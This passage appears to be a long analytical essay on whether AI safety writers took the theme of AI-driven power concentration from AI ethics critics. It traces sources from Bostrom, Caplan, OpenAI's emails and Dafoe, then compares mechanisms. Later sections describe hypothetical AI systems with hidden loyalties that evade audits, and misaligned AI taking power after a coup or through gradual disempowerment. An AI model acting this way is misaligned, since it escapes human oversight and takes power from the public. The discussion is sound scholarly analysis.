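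Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported similar objections. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose 2022 paper was also on the list, had argued that AI already in use could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was also on the list, stood by the letter.

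Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." This is a reasonable rule, but the institute did not meet it here. The sentence in question was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence". The *Stochastic Parrots* statement rejected that description, saying that such language inflates what the systems can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. Its writers would accept that AI carries profound risks to society, but not the reason the institute gave. In March 2023, the institute came closer to misquoting the paper than to borrowing from it without credit.

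A better example of missing credit comes from the institute's own defence. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute responds to people who thought it did not care about present harms. It lists "the concentration of economic power" among those harms and thanks "many scholars, business leaders, regulators, and diplomats" for bringing them to light, but names no one. The institute kept updating the page, so this wording may be later than the first version of 31 March. Few readers would expect a bibliography on an FAQ page. Still, the institute acknowledged that other people had done the work but did not help readers find them.

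The institute has since given the subject much more attention. Marking the letter's first anniversary on the institute's website, Aguirre (2024) listed "extreme concentration" among the risks of the race to build more powerful AI, alongside misinformation, mass automation and weapons. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out in March 2026 and which the institute lists among its open letters, warns in its preamble that replacing people with machines means "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions". According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the coalition behind the declaration included the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups, and avoiding concentration of power was one of the declaration's five themes.

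The preamble also criticises an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The 2023 *Stochastic Parrots* statement had accused the institute of sympathy with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans". On both points, the institute now backs language close to that of its critics. The critics may have persuaded it. It may also have reacted to three years in which the companies grew richer and more powerful, or accepted wording that its coalition partners wanted. The order of events fits all of these explanations.

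### The argument that safety's backers helped to create the firms

Gebru was already attacking AI safety's sponsors before the pause letter. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, her 2022 essay for Wired, argued that effective altruism had influenced the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems.

Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, had by then lost his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the advisers to his charitable fund had resigned, saying they believed the fund could not honour most of its grants. Fortune (2022) reported this as a serious loss for AI safety research and described ties between effective altruism and a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The movement was therefore paying for research on the dangers of AI while some of its followers worked for the companies building it.

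Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the argument in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today). In a conversation for Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two explained that the same people, such as Nick Bostrom, kept turning up in several of these movements, and that listing all his connections each time had become unmanageable.

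They argue that the goal of artificial general intelligence has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the people pursuing it build systems that centralise power while using the language of safety. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they also object to the promise of a "safe" system whose applications remain "undefined". Concentrated power is part of the argument, but Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that her main interest was eugenics, so she was not mainly trying to recover credit for earlier research.

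Torres made the point about founders most directly in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres said that the profit motive explains why Google, Microsoft and Amazon put billions of dollars into AI companies, but not why anyone started those companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, had already spent time among people who believed that superintelligent machines would bring either utopia or extinction, and in Torres's account they founded the company because of that belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the loudest voices warning of extinction, helped DeepMind get started and find funding. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that Yudkowsky inspired him and many others to work on general AI. Torres concluded that the people now raising the alarm are largely responsible for the situation. Torres spoke partly as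 a former member of the movement, having worked on AI safety during ten years inside it.

Other evidence supports the connection. Dario Amodei, who wrote early work on alignment, later co-founded Anthropic. Gizmodo's *The effective altruists reportedly have their mojo back thanks to AI*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their fortunes. One of them, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, whom the New York Times calls a founder of effective altruism.

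The Future of Life Institute also had close connections to technology executives. Elon Musk advised it and signed the pause letter, then started a new AI company. In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), Tegmark defended Musk, saying he thought Musk wanted a pause but felt he had to "stay in the game" without one. Asked why he trusted the heads of technology companies to want a good future with AI, Tegmark said he had known them for years, talked with them regularly and could sense it.

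Torres's account fits particular founders much better than it fits everyone who studies AI safety. Torres acknowledged in the interview that many people at these companies reject the ideologies or don't know how close their work is to them. The larger claim, that almost nobody would be discussing general AI without these movements, is very hard to test. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the growing dominance of a few companies to their chips, data and salaries, an explanation that doesn't depend on utopian beliefs. Google would probably still have had far more computers than a university even if nobody had imagined superintelligence.

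None of this shows that a safety researcher took an idea from an AI ethics paper, but it does give some of the later authors a possible conflict of interest. Somebody whose friends, donors or former colleagues run an AI company has a reason to describe concentrated power as a future danger from an unknown actor, and to avoid earlier work that names the company. Critics would still need to show that somebody acted on that reason in a particular text.

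### The claim that few people work on the problem

The texts most open to the charge came later and describe who else works in the field. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* is a 2025 profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism. It gives the problem the organisation's highest priority. Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, and fewer who did so full time.

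That could look like an erasure of their career to anyone who had spent years at the AI Now Institute. But Hadshar also wrote that "lots of people" in governments, the legal system, academia and civil society work on power concentration in general. She began by noting that power is already concentrated, with more than 800 million people living on less than $3 a day and three men together worth over $1 trillion, and she called this a problem in its own right. Her estimate of a few dozen people is for something narrower, though her descriptions differ on how much narrower.

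Hadshar writes in the summary of her profile that few people are working on "AI-enabled power concentration driven by AI specifically". In the ordinary sense of those words, the AI Now Institute does work on this, since its 2023 report was about AI and the growing power of the largest technology companies. Later in the profile, Hadshar explains that she means an extreme kind of concentration, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, and contrasts it with "more moderate" kinds. That definition excludes most of the AI ethics literature, because that literature describes companies that are powerful but still face courts, competitors and elections. A careful reader can work this out, but someone who reads only the summary will think that almost nobody has studied how AI concentrates power.

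Stead and Hobbs leave themselves more open to criticism. They define the extreme case carefully, but only after writing that "relatively few organisations" are working to assess and manage the risks of AI-driven power concentration, which makes the issue "both important and neglected". That remark does not mention extremity, and in the next paragraph they describe AI-driven power concentration as a broad topic, much of which is not extreme. Read literally, their remark means that the whole topic is neglected, including the part that AI ethics and critical technology researchers had been writing about for years. Near the end they make a more modest claim, that many of the risks are under-explored in AI governance research and policymaking. Weber is the only earlier theorist of power they name in the text, though they link to other writing on the subject.

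Neither text explains its count. Hadshar is open about reporting only the people she is aware of, but there may be others she doesn't know about. Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar for comments on their draft, so the two statements are not independent. "Relatively few" could also be true even with every AI ethics organisation included, because most of that field studies discrimination and other harms. The two texts are good evidence that some people concerned with future AI risks believe few people work on the subject, but weaker evidence that they knew of the earlier work and left it out.

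The renaming charge is that critics had said by 2023 that AI concentrates power, that the best-known safety letter of that year did not discuss it, and that a few years later people concerned with extreme AI risks presented it as a new and neglected problem called extreme power concentration. Bender and her co-authors made the first two points themselves. The third is a reconstruction that links their complaint to texts that did not exist in March 2023, so they could not have been accusing Hadshar, Stead or Hobbs at the time.

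In the 2024 interview, Torres and Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, made a different accusation about words, that the movements behind AI safety play a "trick" with their terms. Most people hear "existential risk" and think of everyone dying. According to Torres and Metcalf, the term in this literature also covers a future in which humans survive but never become something greater. Torres added that "humanity" can include our posthuman descendants, so our species could disappear without human extinction having taken place. This complaint is about giving familiar words new meanings rather than giving somebody else's idea a new name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's warning about "rediscovered" concepts comes closer to a charge of renaming, but it describes a general hazard.

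### What critics fear losing along with the credit

A missing citation deprives an academic of some recognition, but the critics have larger concerns, including where funding goes. 80,000 Hours judges a problem by its scale, how neglected it is and how solvable it looks, so a claim that few people work on a problem is also an argument for putting new people and money into it. A donor who believes the field is empty will naturally want to found something, and may not think of supporting a group that has existed for years. The sums specific to this subject were still small in 2025. Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though she said that more was available privately.

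The movement around AI safety has much more to spend in total. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied the AI safety community, told Hendrix that Bankman-Fried's fund had sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester of teaching and do research. Some of them saw the money as an ordinary grant and never asked what the donor wanted to achieve. She and her colleagues had also seen people on web forums suggest hiding a project's links to effective altruism, and she thought more disclosure would show how some voices crowd out others. She describes the movement's resources and habits, but she does not identify a grant that an AI ethics group lost because somebody failed to cite it.

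Critics also worry about access to lawmakers. Metcalf said in the same interview that non-profits in effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much "oxygen" that takes up. Ahmed thought that policymakers who listen to speculative warnings lose time for problems with solutions they could test now, which is a form of the distraction argument. The host, Justin Hendrix, gave the example of one of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, where Schumer had tried to get everyone to estimate the probability that AI would end in doom. But Hendrix also believed that Janet Haven of Data & Society had been there. If so, the critics did have access to the forum, and their difficulty was that Schumer's question reflected the other community's concerns.

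The last issue is whether anyone names the companies responsible. The 2023 *Stochastic Parrots* statement assigned accountability to the builders of AI systems. Hadshar illustrates her argument with a story about two invented firms, Apex AI and Paradox AI, and tells readers that she has no real ones in mind. By 2035 in the story, their executives have quietly gained control of a government council through the AI systems that advise it. She also recommends less adversarial language, noting that "power grabs" sounds "spicier" than "power concentration". Her practical concerns are that confrontation could harden the opposition of people who stand to gain and that detailed warnings could give them ideas. But although the story shows how a company might capture a government, it doesn't identify which companies to watch.

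Stead and Hobbs, by contrast, name Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. They also treat the recent dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War as a warning of what is to come.

People outside AI safety have also been reluctant to talk about power. In 2024, Metcalf and the sociologist Jenna Burrell edited a journal issue for papers on AI and power that had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf recalled that many of the earlier reviewers had said something like "don't name power", or complained that a paper was too negative about the research community. He had seen this pressure even in interdisciplinary computing venues, the kind where AI ethics researchers publish.

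## The reply that safety researchers had their own earlier line of thought on power

Writers on extreme AI risk have their own sources on power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview from about 2024, ends by recommending interviews with the economist Bryan Caplan and the law professor Nita Farahany, an essay on malevolent leaders by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, and a 2018 research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. None of these belongs to the AI ethics literature. If safety researchers learned about concentrated power from writers like these, they didn't need to take the idea from their critics. Whether that is a good reply depends on who the older writers thought would hold the power, how they thought it would be gained, and whether they thought it would be bad.

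### One decision-maker for the whole world

The oldest text in this line is Bostrom's short philosophical note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom based the note on informal remarks from 2002, and a journal published it in 2006.

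Bostrom left open who or what would hold this power. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictator, a superintelligent machine, a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced, or even a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced on one another. He was more specific about how a singleton might arise. One group could get far ahead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then use its lead to stop anyone else from catching up. Surveillance and mind control could keep the singleton in place, perhaps forever. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

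Bostrom didn't think a singleton would necessarily be bad. It could solve problems that rival powers can't, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble to colonise space. Another advantage he listed was protection against a danger close to the current warning about AI, that a state, an elite group or one person could gain a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous resources. He suggested creating a singleton in advance as a safeguard, which might share the benefits more fairly. Both the danger and the safeguard concentrate power, but they differ in who holds it and how they got it.

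Bostrom also saw what could go wrong. When one country ruins its economy, others may overtake it, some of its people can leave, and its neighbours offer a better example. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. Stead and Hobbs's third condition for extreme power concentration, that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it, is much the same worry 21 years later. But in 2005 Bostrom named no company and did not discuss who owned the computers or the data.

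Bostrom returned to the singleton in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, cites pages 104 to 107 for the idea. Dafoe later cited the book for a different danger, that people might build superhuman AI systems whose goals do not match human values. In that case the machine could end up with the power, and its makers might lose control along with everyone else.

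### Why dictatorships have ended so far

Bostrom and a co-editor also asked Caplan to write about totalitarianism for a book on global catastrophes, as Caplan reported on the economics site Econlib (2005). His chapter came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had not lasted. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat. Stalin and Mao starved millions and still ruled until they died, and their regimes softened only when new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. Senior officials had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, but then it would fall behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian state would be much more stable if there were no free countries left, and that world government was therefore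 the most dangerous political development to avoid.

He expected a ruling party and its leader to hold the power. He feared technologies that would solve the problem of succession: brain scans to expose secret sceptics in the party, drugs to make people docile, genetic screening, and treatments to keep a dictator alive. He thought better surveillance would make little difference, because a regime can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He did not discuss AI, but he did use the phrase "concentration of power". He blamed such concentration for letting the quirks of leaders decide the fate of millions, as when Stalin ignored the evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

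Caplan had no doubt that a world totalitarian government would be bad. Writing on Econlib in 2008, he estimated a 5 per cent chance that one will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also warned that turning to world government to handle catastrophic risks could prepare the way for it. Three years earlier, Bostrom had seen possible benefits in that kind of remedy, so this early line of thought already included disagreement about whether concentrated power was a danger or a safeguard.

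### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Unlike Bostrom and Caplan, the founders of OpenAI named a company, though in private. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles messages made public through a later lawsuit and the company's own posts. It includes Altman's draft of the December 2015 launch announcement, which said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Two months later Musk complained that DeepMind, which Google owned, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In an April 2016 press comment, he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling the power of AI.

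OpenAI stated a milder version in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed. It wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Sharing benefits is different from sharing control, as Altman's plan of June 2015 in the *Email Archives* shows. He wanted to use general AI for "individual empowerment" and thought a distributed future was the safest. But he also proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, a board of five would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

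OpenAI's founders quarrelled over control in September 2017, while negotiating to turn it into a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted majority ownership and to be chief executive. He wrote that his initial control would change quickly, and that he would end up with about a quarter of the influence on a larger board. A week later, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they shared this fear, and so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They admitted that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because it had seemed hubristic to imagine succeeding.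 Musk ended the talks within minutes of receiving their email.

OpenAI picked these messages to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so the selection is not neutral. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the main passage as part of the court record, so its authenticity is not in doubt. The emails are good evidence that, by 2015, people building AI worried about one party controlling it. They cannot support a claim to have published first, because outsiders could not read them until years later. Their writers were also founding one of the companies whose power the critics now object to.

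In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI publicly pledged to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It did not say who might gain that power or how, and the word "unduly" allows some concentration. The pledge covers uses of AI and does not limit OpenAI's own growth. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources and to stay at the cutting edge. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. This would make a reckless race less likely, but it would also leave one fewer independent developer.

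### From totalitarian rule to market structure

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) came closest to bringing governments and companies into one account. He listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, beginning with "robust totalitarianism". Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders, and leave democracies open to capture. The second and third sources were war between great powers and AI that does not share human values. The fourth was competition, which would force each actor to keep choosing between what it values and whatever brings more power and wealth, until its values eroded. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and in that respect the argument resembles the later work on gradual disempowerment.

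Dafoe also warned of "an oligopolistic global market structure", in which a handful of firms dominate. He used the same phrase in the abstract of a January 2018 talk at Stanford, *Governing the AI Revolution*. The talk came more than two years before Ahmed and Wahed's study, but Dafoe was setting questions for others to answer, whereas Ahmed and Wahed had measured the problem. Going by the agenda's table of contents, he gave about two pages to forms of government and two to international political economy, compared with nine on AI safety and seven on international security.

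The usual categories of AI risk are accidents and misuse. In 2019 Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot wrote about structural risk, which comes from the conditions under which people build and use AI. In slides from the same year, Dafoe (2019) listed sources of such risk, including competitive incentives, irreversible achievements, and unclear responsibility. These dangers can arise even if nobody in particular holds the power. Nissenbaum had already written about unclear responsibility in 1996. On another slide, Dafoe asked what levers of influence the American government has over AI companies, a question about firms that already existed.

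In the 2020 report The Windfall Clause, by Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and colleagues, the likely power holder is a firm. They proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial share of the world's economic output. The company's power would come from its wealth, and O'Keefe and colleagues thought it would be bad for so few people to keep so much of it. Their clause would share out the money but leave the company in control of the technology.

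### How far the dates help

The dates refute the simplest version of the priority claim, that nobody in AI safety thought about power until AI ethics researchers raised it. Bostrom's note, Caplan's chapter and the July 2017 first draft of Dafoe's agenda all predate FAccT. Dafoe finished the agenda in August 2018, before any of the main texts behind the critics' claim appeared.

FAccT is a poor starting point, though, because critical technology research is much older than the conference. If Roger Clarke's 1988 work on dataveillance counts as part of the critics' tradition, that tradition is older than the safety researchers'.

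The subject of each text matters more than a difference of a few years in date. Bostrom was writing about a hypothetical ruler of the world and Caplan about political parties. Neither studied who owned the chips, paid the researchers or sold software to welfare offices, as critics did between 2019 and 2023. Dafoe and the OpenAI founders did consider companies, Dafoe briefly and the founders in private. The critics therefore still have the earlier detailed account of the power of existing AI firms, though Bostrom wrote before any of them about the possibility that whoever controls a far more capable AI could rule permanently.

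The subject also stayed marginal within AI safety for years. When 80,000 Hours wrote its overview in about 2024, Dafoe's six-year-old agenda was the only recommended item devoted to AI, and in 2025 Hadshar still counted few people working on the extreme form of the problem. The Future of Life Institute largely left the subject out of its 2023 pause letter, even though it helped to fund Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) and hosts Dafoe's 2019 slides on its website.

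Rose Hadshar links the early texts with the recent ones. Dafoe singled her out among the people whose comments and conversations had helped his 2018 agenda, and Bostrom and colleagues thanked her as well. In 2025 she wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. She had evidently met the subject inside the safety community by 2018, so there is a real possibility that she came to it independently of AI ethics scholarship. That does not settle whom she should have cited by 2025.

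The acknowledgements and footnotes also show that the two communities knew of each other. Bostrom and colleagues cited FAT/ML, a series of workshops on fairness and accountability in machine learning, as an example of existing work on AI governance. They cited it for research on fair and transparent algorithmic decisions, not for anything about power. In 2018, that was a reasonable description of what most of the field published.

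### Whether safety writers objected to concentration itself

A critic can accept all these dates and still object that early safety writers often tolerated concentrated power as long as the right people had it. Altman's board of five is an obvious example. Bostrom and colleagues gave a more considered one in a paper they began in 2016. They imagined that superintelligence might lead to a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build, in a world too divided to control it. They suggested that one possible response was to prefer paths of AI development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. The actor might do this by controlling the dangerous technology centrally, or by monitoring well enough to catch anyone who tried to use it for destruction.

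Bostrom later argued that a civilisation able to survive every such invention would need worldwide surveillance in real time. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* criticises this proposal because a system built for protection would be ready for a tyrant to use. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* makes a related complaint about OpenAI's Charter, that the company claims a duty to all of humanity but skips the question of who counts as "we" and who rules whom. It makes the same complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut AI development down. Neither article is a work of AI ethics, but DAIR's 2023 objection to power "in the hands of a few people" is similar, because it applies however well-meaning those people are.

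The objection is fair to Altman's plan, which gave outsiders no way to overrule the five, but less fair to the others. Bostrom counted a democratic world republic as a possible singleton and warned that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. Caplan thought that even a world government founded for good reasons might decay into tyranny. Sutskever and Brockman answered the objection most directly. They told Musk that his stated intentions were not enough and that they wanted a structure in which he could not become a dictator, which is an argument against relying on having the right person in charge. They still assumed that a small group, including themselves, should build AGI.

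Where the objection succeeds, it casts doubt on whether the two literatures identified the same harm. The critics think it is already unjust for a few companies to hold so much power, while Bostrom and colleagues thought concentrated power could turn out well or badly, depending on who held it and what the alternative was. Even then, the objection does not show that anyone borrowed the idea, because people who argued about which actor should have a decisive advantage had plainly noticed that AI might provide one.

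OpenAI has kept this ambiguity in its more recent promises. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or power will be decentralised and held by people, and that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He also wrote that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI, but he did not explain how. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he left out the possibility of a market with many competing providers. His version of decentralisation is compatible with everyone using AI from the same company. In Lazar's terms, users would gain power to do more, while the company could keep its power over them.

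## The reply that the mechanisms differ

Even if safety researchers had their own sources, they could still have described the same problem as AI ethics researchers. They deny this on the grounds that the mechanisms, the steps by which someone gains control, are different. In the earlier AI ethics literature, companies gain power because they own scarce computers and data, pay many of their potential critics, and sell systems that take over other people's decisions. Two works from 2025 consider far more capable AI systems. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence without anyone seizing it. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours draws on both.

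### Doing without other people's cooperation

Large projects need many people, and those people can refuse. Hadshar cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. The leader of such an organisation has to convince its staff that their work is good, or at least acceptable. If AI systems could do the work instead, the leader would not have to convince anybody. Hadshar treats this as the main source of the danger.

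Money would also become more powerful. Employers today have to find people with the right skills, those people can turn the job down, and beyond a certain size an organisation gains little from hiring more. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said AI workers would have none of these limits. Their owner could make more copies as long as there was enough computing power to run them. Rich people and companies could then turn money into work, and work into more money, much faster than they can now.

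Most other people would lose their means of resistance. A worker with no savings can still go on strike, because nobody can confiscate the ability to work. But a strike gives workers no leverage if an AI system does the job better and more cheaply. Hadshar therefore doesn't think generous state payments would solve the problem. People living on them might be comfortable, but they would have nothing to withhold if the state became oppressive.

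Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy, employed people pay more tax. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the loss of this reason the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on oil or diamonds to exploit or neglect their people. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong before it had oil money, or because it depends on oil less than the others do. If the second explanation is right, strong institutions might not protect a country that drew nearly all its revenue from AI.

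Soldiers matter most for a seizure of power. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but an army of AI systems could change that because plotters would no longer need human troops. Some of Hadshar's own examples complicate this argument, however. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These plotters needed very little active help as long as the rest of the army stayed out of the way, which it may do out of fear or confusion, or because it believes the coup has already succeeded. AI might therefore help plotters less with the fighting than with misleading everyone else during the coup and governing afterwards without willing officials.

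All of this depends on AI replacing people, which may happen long after it becomes able to. Hadshar cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The forecast gave full automation of labour about a 20 per cent chance before 2050, and a 50 per cent chance only by 2116. The two questions sound much alike, but the dates are 69 years apart, so neither is a firm basis for the argument.

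### AI systems loyal to a few people

If AI systems replace human staff, whoever the systems obey gains the power that the staff used to share. A head of state could have government and military systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Other people could see this and object, unless AI had already replaced the officials whose job was to object. Alternatively, the leaders of an AI company or a foreign government could give systems a hidden loyalty, so that the systems seem to work normally while serving somebody else's interests. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

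Secret loyalty is still mostly hypothetical. According to Hadshar, researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but these were basic and easy to detect. Better tests might expose more sophisticated ones. But an auditor might not get enough access to run the tests, and if one company were far ahead, there might be no one else with a system good enough to examine its products.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi objected that armed forces are usually slow to adopt new technology. Hadshar answered that this made her more worried, because an army that has moved slowly for years and then suddenly has to hurry will have little experience of checking AI systems properly.

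### How one developer could pull ahead

If an AI system could do the work of AI researchers, the company that owned it could run many copies, use them to build a better system, and then use that system to build the next. Safety researchers call the resulting rapid improvement an intelligence explosion. Rivals could do the same, so the leader would keep its advantage only if it started far enough ahead or its first gains were very large.

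Such a company could become far richer than any that exists today. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about 0.6 per cent of world output. Hadshar notes that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and that a developer with even a temporary monopoly on AI able to do that work might earn trillions. In the most extreme version, which Davidson calls outgrowing the world, one company or country keeps growing faster than everyone else until it controls almost all production. The conditions for this are demanding, since the leader would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the benefits of trade, and stop its own people from letting the technology spread.

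### Institutions that nobody steers

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people can lose influence without anyone planning it and without a sudden improvement in AI. They start from the idea that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed human work and thought. A company that replaces staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors then have to do the same. As people earn and produce less, companies and governments have less reason to respond to them. Changes in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another, which makes each of them harder to correct.

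Culture is the least obvious part of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson praises the observation that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A society that ran on AI labour could adopt beliefs that harmed its people without becoming poorer or weaker.

A finance ministry might ask an AI system to draft its budget. Economists check the drafts at first, but the system is usually right, so the ministry does not replace the economists who retire. The minister can still reject a draft, but eventually nobody at the ministry can write another. The company that made the system may gain nothing from this and may not know it has happened. In a coup or a monopoly, power passes from one group of people to another, but here the minister loses control and no other person gains it.

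*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the EA Forum, accepts Kulveit and colleagues' model of how the economy, culture and politics affect one another but disputes the starting conditions they assume.

### Would some people stay in charge?

Safety researchers disagree about how gradual disempowerment would end. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions either involve misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not do what people want, or leave power with a few humans. He sees gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at the risk of concentrated power, but not as an important risk of its own.

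Several people raised similar objections in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong. One asked how shareholders would lose their money, since if AI systems ran every company but people still owned the shares, those people should receive most of the profits and could spend them as they liked. The reader also asked why a politician could not win an election by promising to end a policy that left everyone starving. They wanted at least one simple story in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems whose values no human shared.

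One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could still happen in a world much like the one the reader described, and expected that world to begin changing when AI systems gained rights. If they could own property, for example, their earnings would not have to go to a shareholder.

Another participant in the discussion quoted an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which suggests that people could keep most of their influence. Suppose a misaligned AI owns 1 per cent of the world's resources and devotes all of them to shaping the distant future, while people own the rest and devote a tenth of it to the same purpose. The AI would have roughly 10 per cent of the influence, about ten times its share of the resources, but people would keep the other 90 per cent.

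*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues, on the contrary, that even if every AI system did what its user and developer wanted, people would voluntarily hand over more and more power until AI controlled the future, and humanity would probably not survive for long. This wouldn't require a technical failure, because people often want things that harm them later. As a commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* argued, an assistant that respects a person's wish not to question a cherished belief is doing what the person wants, even if the belief leads to disaster.

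Holding formal authority would not guarantee control either. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he decides neither how much they collect nor how the government spends the money. But English kings resisted the loss of their powers. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, and the victors beheaded him. It would be much more unusual for power to be lost without anyone resisting or even noticing.

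A coup might not leave people in charge either. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters who seize power with AI have to trust the AI, and cannot easily use other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself.

This disagreement affects how much of the safety literature is new. If a few people end up in charge, the result is the kind of concentrated power that DAIR objected to in 2023. If nobody does, power is not concentrated among people, and none of the main ethics texts describes that outcome. Hadshar's definition of extreme power concentration also excludes it, because it requires that some humans still hold power. So the outcome with the best claim to be new is also the one several safety researchers find hardest to believe. Others do not separate the two outcomes. One LessWrong commenter gave a single figure of about 40 per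 cent for the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration.

### The old and new mechanisms compared

The table compares these mechanisms with the main ethics and critical texts of 2019 to 2023. "Extension" means the earlier texts describe a similar process on a smaller scale or with less capable systems.

| Mechanism in safety writing | Closest earlier mechanism | Relation |
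|---|---|---|
| A few developers own the best systems and grow richer and more influential | Companies own the chips, data and expertise | Same |
| Automated research widens one developer's lead | Companies own the chips, data and expertise | Extension |
| Powerful actors weaken the public's ability to understand events | Companies pay researchers who might criticise them | Extension |
| AI labour replaces workers, soldiers and officials who could refuse | Automated systems take decisions away from front-line staff | Extension |
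| Institutions rely on AI and become hard to correct | Automated systems obscure who is responsible and make it hard to object | Extension |
| Governments stop depending on workers' taxes | None | Without counterpart |
| AI systems are loyal to a few people | None | Without counterpart |
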